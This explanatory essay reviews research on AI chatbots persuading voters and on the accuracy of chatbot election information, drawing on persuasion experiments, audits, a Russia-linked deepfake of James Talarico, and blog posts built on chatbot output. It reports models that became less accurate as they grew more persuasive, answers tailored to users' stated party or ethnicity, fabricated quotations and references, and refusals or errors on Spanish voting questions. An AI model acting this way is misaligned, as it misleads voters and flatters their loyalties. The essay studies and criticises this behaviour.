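Two studies published in December 2025 dealt with more ordinary political choices than whether to believe a conspiracy theory. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in *Nature*, reporting four experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

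In the US presidential experiment, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that voters in all three countries moved toward the candidate they liked less. The effects were much larger than those of typical political advertising, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

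A 3.9-point shift in how warmly people regard a candidate does not move 3.9% of the vote, because most Trump voters who become slightly less hostile to Harris still vote for Trump. But partisans in the last months of a presidential race are among the least open-minded voters, and if a strict demand-side explanation were right, their views would not change at all.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied opinions on policy in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The strongest standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up to the first of their three experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

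They also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values or any other strategy they tried. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personalization, which had worried people most, added only about 0.4 points on average, even when the researchers trained models on the participants' age, politics and other details.

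Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample than earlier studies of the question, so their result on conversation probably deserves more weight.

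AI has also improved relative to human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared it with random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. A campaign could no longer count on talented people to be more persuasive than AI, at least in written conversation.

### More persuasive, less accurate

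In the *Science* study, fact-checking software, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to argue by presenting information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. With the most persuasive combination of settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

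In the study, models were more persuasive when they made more claims, whether or not the claims were true. One model, when told to use fabricated information, made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. A model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation probably makes false ones because it runs short of good ones.

This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which banning false claims made the case for the theory much weaker. The subject matter likely explains the difference. People can argue either side of a question about health spending or immigration with true claims, so lying adds little. About nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false, and accurate evidence for a false theory is hard to find. If this explanation is right, invented evidence matters most for the claims people usually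 call misinformation.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, even when instructed to stay truthful. David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, told AIhub that an argument built from accurate claims can still mislead by what it omits.

### Wanting to believe and choosing to listen

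These results are hard to reconcile with a strict demand-side explanation. Believers partly gave up a belief they had chosen to hold, and partisans came to view the other candidate more favorably. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found no reliable link between people's politics and how far the AI could persuade them, while trust in AI was a much better predictor. In the earlier example of a person who attends to five falsehoods a day and believes one, a sufficiently good argument could lead that person to believe two of the same five.

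Quality therefore matters even if quantity doesn't. Tailoring an argument to the person also matters, but apparently in a narrow sense. Knowing that somebody is a 50-year-old Conservative helps very little, whereas answering the reason they have just given seems to help more. A leaflet can't do that, and before 2023 only a person could, which was expensive.

Cowen has a good reply, however, because his 2003 paper says that people discard information that hurts their pride, and the easiest way to discard an argument is to avoid hearing it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. The experiments show that people accept more than a strict demand-side explanation allows. But they show very little about who would choose to receive the messages, because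 the researchers recruited people and gave them an AI to argue with. In the voter experiments, participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading one of the 200-word messages shifted opinion by about 7 points. Campaigns have long been able to print 200 words on a leaflet, yet the field experiments on campaign contact found no effect on average. Some of the gap must come from the subject, since opinions on a particular policy are easier to change than loyalty to a party. But much of it is presumably because participants in the experiment read the message, while voters throw the leaflet away.

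Suppose one voter in a hundred talks to a campaign's chatbot and moves 4 points as a result. The average shift across all voters is then 0.04 points, and a month later perhaps a third of that is left. A campaign could avoid most of the decay by waiting until the last week, but it would still have to find voters to talk to the chatbot. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*, estimates that a campaign could set up such a chatbot in a few weeks for about $50,000 in computing costs, but doubts that many voters would talk to it for long.

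The *Framework* paper estimates that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It adds that traditional methods are much easier to scale up. The paper concluded in May 2025 that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, but that the risk would grow as more people used them. That conclusion is consistent with the absence of large observed effects in 2024.

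Participants in the *Science* study could have stopped after two turns without losing their fee, but they continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes. People seem to enjoy arguing with a chatbot once they have started. But these participants had signed up to take surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues call the need for people's voluntary attention perhaps the most important limit on what their results mean in practice.

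Rival messages are another obstacle. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already hold two-way text conversations with voters. If both sides do this, some of their effects should cancel out. Opponents can also accuse a chatbot of political bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is biased. In that study, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists, so the same suspicion can also make people less receptive to accurate information.

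Cowen's reply is weakest when the audience already exists. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that instructed its chatbot to favour one side, or failed to notice that it did, would not have to attract people's attention, which most propagandists fail to do. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the misleading AI as more informative and more collaborative than the honest one. The experiments don't show that any company has done this.

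### Warnings against election rumours

The same tools can also be used to counter false claims. Before the 2024 US election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, Caltech and Cambridge tested "prebunking", which means warning people about a false claim before they meet it. For each of five rumours, including ones about voter fraud and hacked elections, they gave a language model an article promoting the rumour and official answers to questions about election security, and had it write a short warning (*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, 2024).

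Of the 4,293 registered voters who took part, some read the warning and others read an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour. Savat (2026) reports in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that the researchers had adapted this article from the right-wing site Breitbart. On a scale of 0 to 10, confidence in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had not read the warning and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had.

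The warning made a difference of about half a point, and part of that remained a week later. It worked about equally well for both parties. Once the researchers had refined the instructions, warnings that a human had reviewed did no better than those straight from the model. That matters in the last days of a campaign, when a rumour can spread faster than anyone can write a careful rebuttal.

The warning did less to protect trust in elections than to counter the rumour. Confidence that votes would be counted accurately nationwide fell in both groups after they read the rumour, but by about 0.2 points less among people who had read the warning. A week later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

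The group that saw no warning also provides some evidence against Cowen's view. Its members believed a rumour more after reading an ordinary article adapted from one already in circulation, so supply had some effect once people read it. But the survey showed people both the article and the warning, and outside a survey many of the people most attached to a rumour would never open the warning. In *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, Linegar told Caltech that the team is trying shorter formats, such as social media posts and videos, and is working with state officials on chatbots that answer voters' questions from their own state's laws and procedures.

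## What chatbots tell voters

In October 2026, 21% of US adults told the polling centre AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a poll in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. In another poll, from the newsletter Anchor Change, only 9% of voters said they had ever used it to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between these polls, since someone who asks a chatbot when polling places open may not think of that as learning about politics. Many people also see AI answers without asking for them. According to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries above their search results.

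Cowen suggested in 2023 that language models might help people by letting them ask for relatively objective answers. Many voters seem to want this, since 43% of those in the Anchor Change poll who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check claims. For this to work, the answers have to be mostly right and shouldn't change to suit the person asking. "Relatively objective" also implies a comparison with whatever people would otherwise have consulted, and few audits make that comparison.

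### Questions about political falsehoods

Cowen's main example was the belief that Trump won in 2020, and chatbots now handle such claims fairly well. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting. The researchers drew on the biographies and social media feeds of election deniers, so the questions seemed to come from someone who wanted agreement. All six chatbots declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed. The chatbots did get some details wrong. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, explained why bribing a single election worker was unlikely to rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

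Chatbots did worse in 2024. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, experts rated about half of the answers from several models as inaccurate. One of Claude's answers called the fraud allegations in Georgia "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld Biden's win there.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) does compare chatbots with search engines. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with internet access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though a search engine passed if a single relevant link on the first page avoided repeating the falsehood.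 The sample is small, but the result supports Cowen's use of "relatively".

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. Microsoft's Bing summaries failed to debunk false claims most of the time. The company said its answers were based on search results and that it encouraged users to check the sources.

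Chatbots usually answer questions about familiar rumours correctly, but they are much worse at judging whether pictures and recordings are authentic. The Brennan Center's researchers used AI tools to make fake election material, including a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. They failed again after a California law began requiring companies to offer free tools for detecting AI-made media.

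### Whether the answer depends on who asks

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models election questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and 22 variations of each, or just over 12,000 queries per model. The team, then at MIT, collected more than 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

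Some of the variations added a line about the user, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Every model's answers changed to some degree. Answers from Google's Gemini models changed most, followed by those from the Claude models and then OpenAI's GPT models. The changes were largest for questions about the candidates, campaign events and the significance of the election. A changed answer may be just as accurate and only emphasize an issue the user is likely to care about. But if people want information that flatters their loyalties, as Cowen argued in 2003, a chatbot that adapts to those loyalties could supply it. The Brennan Center's results suggest that newer chatbots don't go as far as endorsing plain falsehoods about elections.

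Cen and colleagues also found that the same model's answers could imply different winners. Many models refused to predict the result, so the researchers inferred predictions from their other answers. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of Harris voters, 30% of Trump voters and 52% of all voters would give a certain answer in an exit poll. If everyone voted for one of the two, Harris's share *h* has to satisfy 70*h* + 30(1 − *h*) = 52, so *h* is 0.55 and Harris wins. The same model's estimates for another exit-poll question might imply that Trump wins. Such contradictions are a good reason not to treat a chatbot's election forecast as a considered opinion.

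The answers also changed over the four months, sometimes abruptly and without an announced update that would explain the change. All 12 models came out before July 2024, so the exact results are dated. Some team members took part in a new study of the 2026 election. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that the researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, though Adam Berinsky, one of the leaders, said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

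### Deadlines, polling places and candidates

Audits have found widely different error rates in chatbots' answers to practical questions, such as where and when to vote, even though these questions ought to be easier because nobody's pride depends on the answers.

The best result comes from States United, an elections nonprofit. In the autumn of 2025 it found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers. Early in 2026 it collected 402 more answers and found no errors. But at least 79 of those were only lists of links, which leave little room for factual errors, because Google had stopped writing summaries for many election questions. Correct answers were also often incomplete. When researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 89% of the time, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers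 overall.

A larger test in the autumn of 2026 was less favourable. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and the consultancy Dewey Digital asked seven AI services about 63 close races, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. When voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

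When NPR covered the test in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Other audits found still more problems:

- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.
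- A study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
- Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for *The Washington Post*, covering addresses in every US county. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate race that did not exist, and the chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time.

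These figures partly measure different things. A deadline is one fact, but a voter guide may contain 20 or more. A chatbot that gets each fact right 98% of the time would still make at least one error in about a third of 20-fact guides, if its errors are independent. None of these audits measured how voters would have done with a search engine or a knowledgeable friend. They therefore show that chatbots make mistakes, but not that voters would be better off without them.

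### The Talarico video

The most serious known case of the 2026 campaign was a deliberately false video accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual abuse. The video, which was probably AI-generated, appeared online on 20 October, the day after early voting began in the state. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The group made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

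The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The sources AI Overview cited did not mention it. Google and Microsoft, which had both announced midterm safeguards in September, did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment. A voter who heard only "yes" would be badly misled, even though the answer was in one sense correct because the video did accuse him.

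*AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by the former intelligence official Jessica Brandt, attributes the problem to a "data void", a period when a claim is circulating but no reliable source has written about it yet. The propagandists may not have been targeting chatbots. Search engines have had the same problem for years, but they show a list of sources, whereas a chatbot turns whatever it finds into an answer.

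Brandt argues that chatbots spread the falsehood to a much broader audience than a social media post could have. There is no evidence for that, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked chatbots about it. Most of them had presumably already heard the accusation, so the chatbots probably confirmed it more than they spread it. That is still bad, because these people were trying to check it. Talarico's win shows only that the video did not lose him the seat.

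### Wanting the truth and getting a falsehood

Demand for falsehoods does not explain these errors. In the first section's example, a person stops at five falsehoods a day because they want no more. Someone who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline wants the correct date but may get a wrong one. If a million people ask about voting and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, 59,000 people are at risk. If demand for accurate information rose, more people would ask, and that number would grow.

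Scarce attention offers less protection here too. Even if a voter never reads an obscure website full of wrong candidate lists, a chatbot may draw on it to answer that voter's question. Schaul and Duncan found that errors in the voter guides often came from websites that also appeared to have been made with AI. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is a supply-side effect that doesn't depend on anyone wanting false information.

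Cowen could reply that demand still helps correct such errors, because people who want accurate answers will move to the chatbots that provide them. The improvement since 2024 fits this. But voters often can't tell that a deadline is wrong until the real one has passed, so competition may work slowly. A better reply would be that honest mistakes are easier to correct. Someone with the wrong polling place has no reason to keep believing it, and a postcard from the county will probably correct the mistake. People who believe an election was stolen do have a reason to keep believing it, though conversations with a chatbot can weaken even beliefs like theirs.

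### Two posts on Marginal Revolution

Cowen's own blog provides two small examples of the same risk. A post from late February 2023 presented the philosopher Francis Bacon as an important 17th-century critic of the printing press and quoted him at length, with chapter and section numbers, but the quotations were fabricated. Ingram (2023), in *A note about Francis Bacon, and the ChatGPT engine*, pointed out that one of them had the words "please say more" in the middle, which looked like an instruction to a chatbot. Several commenters inferred that ChatGPT had written the post. That is plausible but unconfirmed, and Ingram allowed that the post might be satire. The Nation's *Just Because ChatBots Can’t Think Doesn’t Mean They Can’t Lie* reports that Cowen did not answer questions about the post before the magazine went to press, and later removed it without explanation. By then the post was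 appearing in Google searches for criticism of the printing press.

In the second case, from 2025, Cowen wrote that Berthold Lasker, brother of the chess champion Emanuel Lasker, had developed in the 1880s what became known as "Fischer Random" chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. He linked to an answer from o3, an OpenAI model. The blogger David Barry checked the answer's sources, found that they did not support the claim, and called it a hallucination, meaning the model had made it up. Cowen replied that the third volume of a Lasker biography confirmed the claim.

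Barry then got hold of the book. In *Partial retraction of 'Misinformation on Marginal Revolution'*, written as pappubahry, he accepted that the book came close to what Cowen had written. According to the book, Berthold championed random setups in a Berlin café in the 1880s. Barry withdrew the charge of misinformation and regretted not allowing that the claim might be true despite its bad sources. He still objected to the word "developed", because the idea was already old, and to the link, because o3's answer contained many errors and nonexistent references. He also thought the historians who had found the story deserved the credit.

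Barry's mistake is easy to make when checking a chatbot's answer. Invented references are a good reason not to rely on the answer, but they don't show that its main claim is false. Checking that claim requires independent evidence, which in this case meant buying a book. A voter with a question about a deadline can usually find that evidence on the state's election website.
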